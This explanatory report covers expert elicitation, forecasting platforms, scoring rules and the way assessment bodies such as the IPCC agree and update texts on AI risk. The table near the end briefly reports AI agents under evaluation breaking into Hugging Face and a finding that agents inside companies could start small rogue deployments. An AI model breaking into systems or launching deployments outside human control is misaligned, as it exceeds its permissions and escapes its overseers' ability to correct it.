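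The arithmetic mean is the natural choice if one expert has the right model and nobody knows which expert that is. A one-in-three chance that the true probability is 30% contributes ten percentage points to the mean, however small the other two estimates are. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every expert is assessing the same problem with some error, and the errors are roughly symmetrical on the odds scale. It also handles new evidence more neatly, because if a test result doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Doubling each expert's odds before averaging gives 19%, while averaging first and then doubling the odds gives 21%. Research on forecasting tournaments has often favoured averaging on the odds scale, but it draws on large numbers of questions with known outcomes, which are not available for rare disasters.

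The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means matters only if the decision threshold lies between them. A safeguard that costs $80 million and would prevent a $1 billion accident is worth buying if the probability of the accident exceeds 8%. Here the arithmetic mean is above the threshold and the geometric mean is below it, so the decision depends on which one the panel uses. If the safeguard cost $20 million, both means would justify buying it, and at $200 million neither would, so the panel would have no reason to debate the formula.

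If the experts' estimates range from 1% to 30%, the organisers should go back to them before calculating anything. One expert may be thinking of any accident that injures people, and another only of one that kills thousands. If they still disagree afterwards, the organisers should publish all three estimates, both averages and the threshold at which the choice between them matters. They should also choose the main averaging rule before the estimates come in, since anyone who has seen the estimates can pick the rule that gives the result they prefer.

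### Recent use on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute published one of the more useful AI elicitations in July 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted a set of safeguards.

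Most of the experts did not expect models to pass that test until after 2030. Further testing suggested that one of OpenAI's models had already done so by April 2025, so the 1.5% figure applied much sooner than they had expected. This is a good argument for conditional questions, because the organisers could use the existing answers without convening the experts again. But the answers should be treated with caution, since the experts had misjudged the part of the question that somebody could check.

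Forecasts can also be checked against the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which far fewer novices succeeded with AI than forecasters had expected. Together, the two cases suggest that experts were too slow to expect high test scores from AI and overestimated how much AI with those scores would help beginners in a laboratory. Two results are far too few to calculate Cooke's weights, but an assessment body that asked experts for percentiles on questions like these would have a usable set of seed questions within a few years.

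Cyberattacks are easier to divide into steps. In December 2025, researchers working with SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Some estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Others came from language models simulating experts. The approach resembles WASH-1400's and has the same weakness if several steps share an assumption, such as how well a benchmark score predicts success against a real company.

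The simulated experts cost little enough to rerun whenever a new AI model appears, which no human panel could manage. But language models trained on much the same text may make the same errors, and their agreement would then make the result look more certain than it is. An assessment body could use the simulated experts to find which steps matter most, then ask human experts for the probabilities of those steps.

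## Running a forecasting platform

A forecasting platform keeps its questions open, lets people revise their probabilities as news arrives, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known, whereas an expert elicitation usually ends with one set of estimates. An assessment body that runs a platform for several years can learn which forecasters to trust on which subjects. To do this, it has to choose questions, write rules for settling them, recruit forecasters, score and combine their answers, and publish their reasons.

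### Questions and the rules that settle them

Most platforms start from a worry that is too vague to score, such as whether AI will make cyberattacks worse. The organisers have to turn it into questions about events that somebody could check. For example, they could ask, "Before 1 January 2028, will a national cybersecurity agency report that AI agents shut down a hospital's systems for more than 24 hours?" This covers only part of the worry, but forecasts of it can be scored. Several narrow questions usually cover a worry better than one broad one. Before putting a question to forecasters, the organisers should also ask which decision would change, and at what probability.

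Resolution criteria are the rules for settling a question, including the source, the deadline and what happens if the source disappears. A 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, shows why the last rule matters. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four risks that year, including persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, so that question never got an answer, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that checked the results. The questions about the other ratings had clear answers, but they depended on OpenAI's own classifications, which a company can delay or redefine. An independent test costs more to arrange but gives an interested party less control over the outcome.

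Even careful organisers make mistakes with their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they dropped a question about AI in schools because many people had misread it. They also told forecasters that AI assisted 2% of American working hours, a figure that its source later revised to about 4%, and after publication they had to correct their account of the answers to another question. A pilot in which a dozen people explain in their own words what they think each question means would catch many misreadings with little effort.

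### Recruiting forecasters

LEAP recruits computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, mostly from lists of highly cited authors, leading companies and prominent institutes. It also recruits superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past tournaments, and members of the public. The first three surveys included 339 experts.

Getting busy people to take part is hard. On LEAP's full list, 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals and 61 of the 719 computer scientists had completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the respondents resembled the full list in recorded characteristics, and their main conclusions hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If developers' staff with alarming private knowledge are the least willing to answer surveys, the panel will seem less worried than the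 industry is.

Forecasting also takes time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. LEAP pays participants and bases part of the payment on their accuracy, so it needs a way to measure accuracy.

### Two proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance then expects a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

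The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares that distance. If *q* is the forecaster's belief and *p* is the stated probability, the expected score is:

*q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)*

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster says, and the squared term is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark. Brier's original version sums the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, so comparing scores requires knowing which version each platform uses.

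The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its expected value is:

*−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)*

The slope of this expression as *p* changes is *(p − q) / (p(1 − p))*. It is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at *p = q*. The two rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize false certainty. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score is infinite for someone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens. Platforms that use the log score therefore usually limit how close to 0% or 100% a forecast can be.

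A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if rewards are proportional to scores. If the whole prize goes to whoever finishes first among hundreds, a forecaster with an average chance of winning has a reason to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

### Why a good record says little about rare disasters

Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This tenfold error could lead a government not to buy a safeguard that was worth its price. The expected Brier loss from the error is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% gives an expected loss of 0.01, more than 120 times as much. The log score is more sensitive to the rare-event error, with an expected loss of about 0.014, compared with about 0.020 for the other error.

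Even with the log score, it takes a very large number of questions to distinguish the difference from luck. In a set of 100 independent questions like this one, there is a 37% chance that none of the accidents happens. The forecaster who said 0.1% would then score better under either rule than one who correctly said 1%. The expected gap in scores would reach twice its standard error after about 2,000 such questions with the Brier score, or about 1,100 with the log score, and no platform will ever have that many independent catastrophes to ask about.

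A platform can work better for the more common events that come before a disaster, such as near misses, stolen models or safeguards that fail in tests, because they produce enough outcomes to compare forecasters. The organisers then have to assume that forecasters who predict these events well will also predict the disaster well. Cooke's seed questions require the same assumption.

### What the IARPA tournament found

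Much of the evidence on how to run a platform comes from a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA asked roughly 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date. Five research teams each recruited their own forecasters, combined their forecasts, and sent IARPA a probability for every open question each day.

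The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. It had more than 2,000 forecasters in its first season and, by Tetlock's count, about 20,000 over the four years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat the average forecast of a control group by 60% in the first season and 78% in the second. IARPA had set a target of 20% for the first season, and it dropped the other teams after the second.

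The project randomly assigned many of its volunteers to different conditions, so it could test which practices helped. Training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues found that the training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the four seasons. According to Tetlock and Gardner, in the first season people who worked in online teams were 23% more accurate than people who worked alone.

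Selection probably mattered more. After each season the project took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. As a group they stayed ahead, whereas most would have fallen back towards the average if their success had been luck. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites Mellers and colleagues' finding that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Part of that advantage came from working with other good forecasters rather than from individual talent.

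The fourth gain came from extremising, which means pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, for example by squaring its odds. A pooled 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or about 84%. This corrects for the fact that forecasters who each have only part of the relevant information tend to be too cautious, as does their average forecast. Extremising helps less when team members have already shared what they know. It is also dangerous for rare disasters, because squaring the odds turns a pooled 1% into about 0.01%, and there are too few outcomes to show whether that is right. An assessment body should extremise only on types of question where it has tested the adjustment against past results.

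The tournament's most famous and most disputed result comes from the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, who reported in 2013 that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and pointed out that the underlying study compared the project's best pooled forecasts with prices in a prediction market for analysts. Few analysts traded much in that market, and the project's pooling method was better. When the project ran its own market, the two markets did about equally well. This is impressive for volunteers reading the news, but it does not show that they beat analysts with the same tools.

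### Markets or polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities, which the organisers score and combine. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared the two in the IARPA tournament, using forecasts from more than 2,400 people on 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But polls of teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the combined forecast. The polls' advantage was largest in the early months of long questions, when a warning is most useful.

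Markets also work poorly for rare and distant harms. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens within three years costs 3 cents, and a trader believes it is worth 1 cent. To profit, the trader has to tie up 97 cents for three years for an expected gain of 2 cents, and a savings account would usually pay more. The price can therefore stay wrong even when everyone knows it is wrong.

For most assessment bodies, a poll is a better choice than a market, mainly because participants can explain their forecasts. The organisers can combine the answers with one of the pooling rules for expert estimates and report the spread as well as the central estimate. A single market price does not show how much experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. In LEAP's early surveys, each of these accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts.

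Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words explaining their forecasts in LEAP's first three surveys. Ministry officials will not read all of these explanations, but they show which forecasts rest on a premise that has since changed. They also help explain mistakes. The AI Digest's forecasters expected too little progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI could see from their comments that many had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores. The scores alone would not have revealed this error, which was more about companies' behaviour than about technology.

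### The record on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers hoped the two groups would persuade each other. But after months of discussion, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated how well AI would do on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would be and how fast carbon capture would grow. Across all 38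 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Later forecasts did better in some areas:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (2022) | It did, in July 2025 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, in 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
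| Best score on Cybench in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical and nuclear risk rating to "high" in 2025 | 30% chance | It did |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (LEAP experts) | At least 33% |

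The 2025 forecasts are medians from the AI Digest survey, which 421 people answered. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI notes that even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. They were close on several benchmarks, where they could extend a trend, but less accurate on real-world effects, where they had less data.

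The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. In late 2025, LEAP's experts forecast that the score would reach 33% only by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had already solved 3 between them. The experts were too pessimistic, but a test with 15 problems is too small to measure precisely by how much.

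Reviews from later in 2026 reached similar conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts did better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd chose the predictions and scored them himself. Other forecasts expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in their own scenario, *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

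All these misses may come from one mistake. Progress in mathematics, programming and cybersecurity has largely the same causes, so a forecaster who underestimates the general trend will be wrong about all three. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some specialists therefore count the errors since 2022 as a single correlated failure, while others think that the usual method, starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little, works badly for AI. We can't yet tell from the record which group is right. Either way, a platform should print a simple extrapolation of the trend beside its forecasters' median. In the 2022 tournament, individuals did worse than such an extrapolation, and even their pooled forecasts did not clearly beat it.

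The questions that matter most to governments are still unresolved. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist 18% of American working hours by 2030 and to use 7% of the country's electricity, but nobody can score either forecast for years. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeated one of the panel's first questions, on AI's impact on society by 2040. Comparing the answers will show how opinions change but not whether they are right. The 2022 tournament is also little help in deciding whom to believe about extinction, because the people with the best short-term scores held no consistent view of the long-term risks.

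### Conditional questions

A minister considering a rule wants to know what would happen with it and without it. Forecasters can estimate this by answering conditional questions, such as "If companies adopt this safeguard, how likely is a major theft of an AI model within two years?" The biosecurity experts did this when they estimated the risk of a large human-caused epidemic with and without precautions. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much the precautions would reduce the risk.

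Such answers are hard to score. If the companies don't adopt the safeguard, the organisers have to cancel the question. Suppose a platform asks 200 conditional questions, a tenth of the conditions are met, and each harm then has a 1% chance of occurring. The organisers can then score only 20 forecasts, and there is about an 82% chance that none of the 20 harms occurs. They also never see what happens both with and without the safeguard, so they can't score the difference that the minister cares about.

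Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, a safeguard cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, and companies adopt it 80% of the time because they are worried. If it is low, the safeguard cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, and companies adopt it 20% of the time. The chance of harm is then 4.1% given adoption and 2.8% given no adoption, because companies adopt the safeguard more often when the danger is high. A minister who compared only these two numbers would reject the safeguard, even though it halves the risk whether the danger is high or low.

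The organisers can reduce this problem by including the level of danger in the condition. For example, they could ask for one forecast if models have passed a certain hacking test and another if they haven't. A company could also introduce a monitoring system for a randomly chosen half of its accounts, and forecasters could predict the difference in detected misuse between the halves. Random choice removes the link between danger and adoption, but few companies would decide at random whether to use a safeguard against catastrophe.

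In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed another approach, reciprocal scoring, for questions whose answers may never be known. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer separately, and the organisers reward each group for predicting the other's median. This gives forecasters a reason to think hard about a question on extinction, or about a policy that nobody will adopt. But it rewards agreement, so both groups get good scores if they share a mistaken assumption.

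### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI forecasting systems search for news, break a question into parts, make several forecasts and combine them. The main test comparing them with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It draws some questions automatically from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms.

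In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that human benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had scores by July 2026 that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system came from the company Cassi AI.

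Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are good. The human scores date from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare those scores with scores on newer questions, and it admits that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

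Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices that the organisers had shown it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, found that no entrant had reliably beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters' median had not done so either, so this is a weakness of the test as much as of the AI systems. But a system that copies the market is of no use to a body that can look up the price itself.

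Metaculus, which runs public forecasting tournaments, offers a fresher comparison because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions. The professionals beat the best AI team by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, far too small to separate skill from chance. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual AI system. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such cup results to exhibition matches because the entrants don't all compete on equal terms.

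The best AI systems are therefore roughly level with the best humans on short-term questions with clear answers. There is much less evidence about how they do on the questions an assessment body finds hardest. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing them on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the outcome differs.

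AI systems also seem to underestimate AI, as people do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this as another failure. A question that required the prize itself would take much longer to settle, because there is a two-year wait after a proof appears. The institute's staff said that asking a system to imagine it expects fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

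Speed and cost are strong reasons to use AI systems anyway. A team of superforecasters can take weeks and charge thousands of dollars to forecast one question, while an AI system can update hundreds of forecasts overnight. People also forecast better with AI help. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24 to 28%.

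A new platform could have AI systems update its forecasts on routine questions and send a question to human forecasters when the AI forecast moves sharply or approaches the threshold for a decision. It should hide the human forecasts and market prices from the AI systems until they have answered, so that any agreement isn't the result of copying. It should also record which version of a system made each forecast, because a good record for one version is weak evidence that its replacement will forecast well. The organisers should choose AI systems by how well they predict events that haven't happened yet, because in a test on past events a system may have seen the outcome in its training data or in a search result with the wrong date.

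## Agreeing the text and keeping it up to date

The people who own a report's text must agree before any sentence in it can be changed, whereas a number on a forecasting platform can be changed overnight. A party that has approved the wording will find it harder to reject later, but every extra party adds time and may want something taken out. If an assessment body wants its findings to bind governments, it has to accept that the text will take longer to produce and will usually be vaguer than if its authors had written it alone.

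### How the IPCC approves a summary

The IPCC distinguishes three degrees of agreement. Governments "approve" a text by agreeing it line by line and "adopt" it by going through it section by section. They "accept" a text if they have not discussed each line but consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. They accept the long chapters and approve only the Summary for Policymakers, which runs to about 30 pages.

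The IPCC (2018) sets out the steps in its procedures for preparing reports. The comment counts below come from the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change.

1. The authors write a first draft, and experts normally have eight weeks to review it. They sent 23,462 comments.
2. The authors revise the chapters and draft the summary. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to review both. They sent 51,387 comments.
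3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary. They sent 3,158 comments.
4. Delegates and authors meet and go through the summary line by line. The delegates also accept the chapters.
5. The full panel of governments accepts the report. It can note disagreements but can't change the approved summary.

Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can check which objections changed the text.

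Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, describes the plenary in the fourth step. It lasts roughly five days, and the scientists who led the report chair it. The report's authors present the findings behind each passage, delegates propose changes, and everyone looks for wording that no government will oppose. Delegates have to argue from the underlying report or from the IPCC's rules. They may have had the final draft for only a day, or even an hour. At one early session a co-chair arrived with a 40-page summary, and delegates contested every line, and in places every word.

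The written rule says only that the lead authors "should be consulted" on whether the summary matches the chapters, which is weaker than the veto on accuracy they are often said to have. In practice, according to Hughes, the authors judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying report. They can therefore block a false sentence, but delegates can still remove true ones, and some sentences survive only in a vaguer form. The rules also allow authors to change an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary, as long as they list the changes.

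The procedure also favours governments with staff to prepare for it. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, 31.6% of the developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any of the products from two assessment cycles, compared with 12.5% of developed countries. Only 19 developing and transition countries replied, and those that did not reply had probably reviewed less. A government that arrives without a prepared position can approve the text but has little influence on its content.

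### What approval cost in 2014

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation, or limiting climate change. They were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a central question was how far fast-growing developing countries would have to cut emissions. The draft summary had figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Delegates removed these figures, but similar ones stayed in the longer technical summary and the chapters.

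The authors had plenty of warning from the written comments. The IPCC had removed most of the countries' names from these, so Hughes sorted the comments by the position they took. One complaint on the developed countries' side was that the draft had left out the growth in Asian coal use. There was also an objection to a statement about developed countries' historical responsibility, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48% of emissions between 1850 and 2010. On the other side, one request was to delete a phrase about rapid growth in developing countries' emissions, and China wanted figures per person and over longer periods.

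Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote soon afterwards that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text summarising that chapter. They would approve only wording that made none of them uncomfortable.

The delegates had a better case on the country groups than this suggests. Charting emissions by income group highlights China, while charting cumulative emissions per person highlights the United States and Europe. Both charts can be accurate, so the dispute was mostly about emphasis. The authors might have kept more of the material by printing several groupings side by side. Even so, the cuts meant that a minister who read only the summary learned less about where emissions had grown than the evidence allowed.

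### Whether approval binds governments

The usual defence of approval is that governments can't easily disown the findings that remain. Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) make this argument in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, which advises a planned panel on drug-resistant infections. They want the people who must act on an assessment to help make it and so become accountable to it. The climate negotiations offer some support for this argument, as negotiators there don't usually question the approved summaries, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*.

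But a government that has approved a text can still withhold support or ignore it, though it will struggle to argue that the text is wrong. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. The conference ended by inviting countries to use the report, without reopening its wording.

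This is reasonable for a text that negotiators will use for years, but harder to justify for findings on AI, which go out of date quickly. A new body that needs governments' agreement could ask them to approve one or two pages of main findings within a fixed number of days. It should publish the authors' version next to the approved one, so readers can see what the governments removed.

### Consensus and dissent among experts

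Members of the United Nations panel on AI don't have to endorse every point of its preliminary report, and readers can't see where members disagreed. The report does describe some disagreements in the research literature. For example, it explains that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ because researchers make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI.

The *International AI Safety Report* leaves decisions about the text to its chair and writers, which makes late changes easy. They finished writing the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had done much better than earlier models on difficult reasoning tests. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about these results before publication in January. The IPCC could hardly have made such a change without recalling its delegates. But a government that dislikes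 the note can dismiss it as Bengio's personal opinion.

Minority statements let a body publish quickly without hiding disagreement. A well-known example in engineering comes from the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. One member, the physicist Richard Feynman, had found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, and he insisted on adding his own appendix about this. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer.

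The IPCC has a milder version. Since 1991 its rules have required it to explain differing views when it can't reach consensus, and to record them on request. An AI panel could let any member publish a signed dissent of about a page, citing evidence, with a reply from the majority. Some members would use this to help an employer or a government, so each dissenter's declared interests should appear on the same page.

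### Whether consensus hides the extremes

Critics of consensus argue that a group will agree on the middle of a range and leave out the worst cases. They often cite the IPCC's projections of sea level rise. Its 2001 report projected a rise of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100, and its next report, in 2007, projected 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, so the top of the range seemed to have fallen by almost 30 centimetres.

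The new range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the authors thought the models were too poor to estimate it. They said this in the summary, adding that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in line with temperature, and that they could not rule out larger values. But many readers remembered only the figure of 59 centimetres.

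Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer generalised from cases like this in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013). They found that the IPCC's projections had more often been too low than too high on several important measures, including sea level and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They attributed this more to scientists' habits of restraint than to pressure from governments. A scientist who raises a false alarm tends to lose more credibility than one who understates a risk, so even a group without politicians may lean towards the milder estimate.

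A few measures can't establish a general bias, though, and some errors went the other way. In 1990, for instance, the IPCC's central projection was for warming of about 0.3°C per decade, which was faster than the world then warmed. It is also unclear how much consensus affected the 2007 sea-level range, since the authors lacked good models. In an earlier study, three of the same four researchers attributed the missing Antarctic estimate partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC's authors were chosen and worked together.

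Governments can still approve a text that includes extremes. In 2021, they approved a summary that gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, with a "low confidence" label, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The charge of hiding extremes is therefore a stronger argument against giving only one range than against consensus itself. This is relevant to the UN panel, which included only findings with broad consensus in its preliminary report. The panel could add a section on severe possibilities that some members take seriously, and whenever it gives a range, it should say in the same sentence what the range leaves out.

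### How quickly a report goes out of date

The IPCC's current cycle began in 2023 and is due to end in 2029 or 2030. The climate literature has grown faster than IPCC authors can read it. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) reports that the IPCC's first assessment cited studies equivalent to 60% of the indexed climate literature, and its sixth about 15%. Stricter selection may explain some of this fall, but the sixth assessment still ran to about 8,000 pages and may have missed important studies.

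AI reports appear more often, but their subject changes faster. Suppose a body publishes every year and stops considering new evidence two months before publication. Its latest evidence is two months old when the report appears and 14 months old just before the next one. According to the United Nations, one study found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, a 14-month-old figure would understate the current length by a factor of 4 to 11.

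The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* relied on evidence up to late 2025. Several of its statements needed changing within six months:

| Statement in February 2026 | Position by early August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | Out of date: at the rate the UN panel cites, about 55 to 85 minutes would be expected |
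| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week | Out of date: the UN panel's July figure was over a billion for conversational AI |
| Nobody has reported a fully autonomous cyberattack | In doubt: in July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face |
| Current systems can't escape human control in a way that would be hard to reverse | In need of a qualification: METR found in May that agents inside four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones |

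The first two changes were predictable, so the writers could have printed a date and a rate of growth next to each number. The third depended on an event that they could not have planned for in an annual schedule.

### Updates between reports

In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, on 25 November. Spacing the publications more evenly would have helped readers more, because after the main report in late January they waited more than eight months for an update and then got two updates and a new edition within four months.

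The UN panel uses thematic briefs. In July, the United Nations listed possible topics such as the environment, child safety and financial markets, but the first brief, in September, was about the breach of Hugging Face. The panel was right to change its plans. The brief came about ten weeks after the breach, too late to guide the immediate response but early enough to inform governments considering new rules. A panel could set its own trigger for such briefs, for example by promising an update, reviewed by at least two outsiders, within six weeks of any evidence that would change a published grade.

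Medicine has gone further with living systematic reviews. The research team fixes its question and methods in advance, searches the literature on a schedule, often monthly, and updates the review when it finds a relevant new study. The World Health Organization and its partners used this approach for their guideline on covid drugs, which they first published in September 2020 and then revised many times. This allowed the WHO panel to switch to recommending against antibody treatments after the omicron variant arrived.

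Keeping a review current takes a lot of work, so researchers usually do it only for questions that meet three conditions. The answer must matter to a decision, the existing evidence must be weak enough for a new study to change the answer, and new studies must be likely. Whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work is one such question. A chapter on the history of AI policy can wait for the annual report because its subject meets none of the conditions.

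If the text keeps changing, two governments may quote different versions at the same meeting, and a regulator may be unable to check what the evidence showed when it made a decision. Buck and colleagues see a similar conflict between continuously updated databases and the IPCC's role in giving negotiators a stable account. Publishing each update as a numbered version with a short list of changes, and keeping every version in a permanent archive, would solve most of these problems.

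### Using AI to read the literature

AI tools could reduce the work of frequent updates. Al Khourdajie describes how they can help at each stage. Experts set the question, and software searches for papers by meaning as well as by keyword. The experts then label a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from those labels how to sort the rest. Other programs group papers by topic or show which ones cite each other. In September 2025, Al Khourdajie judged that the tools could not critically assess a study's quality or properly weigh conflicting results. AI models have improved since then, so a panel should test current tools on its own literature before deciding how much to delegate.

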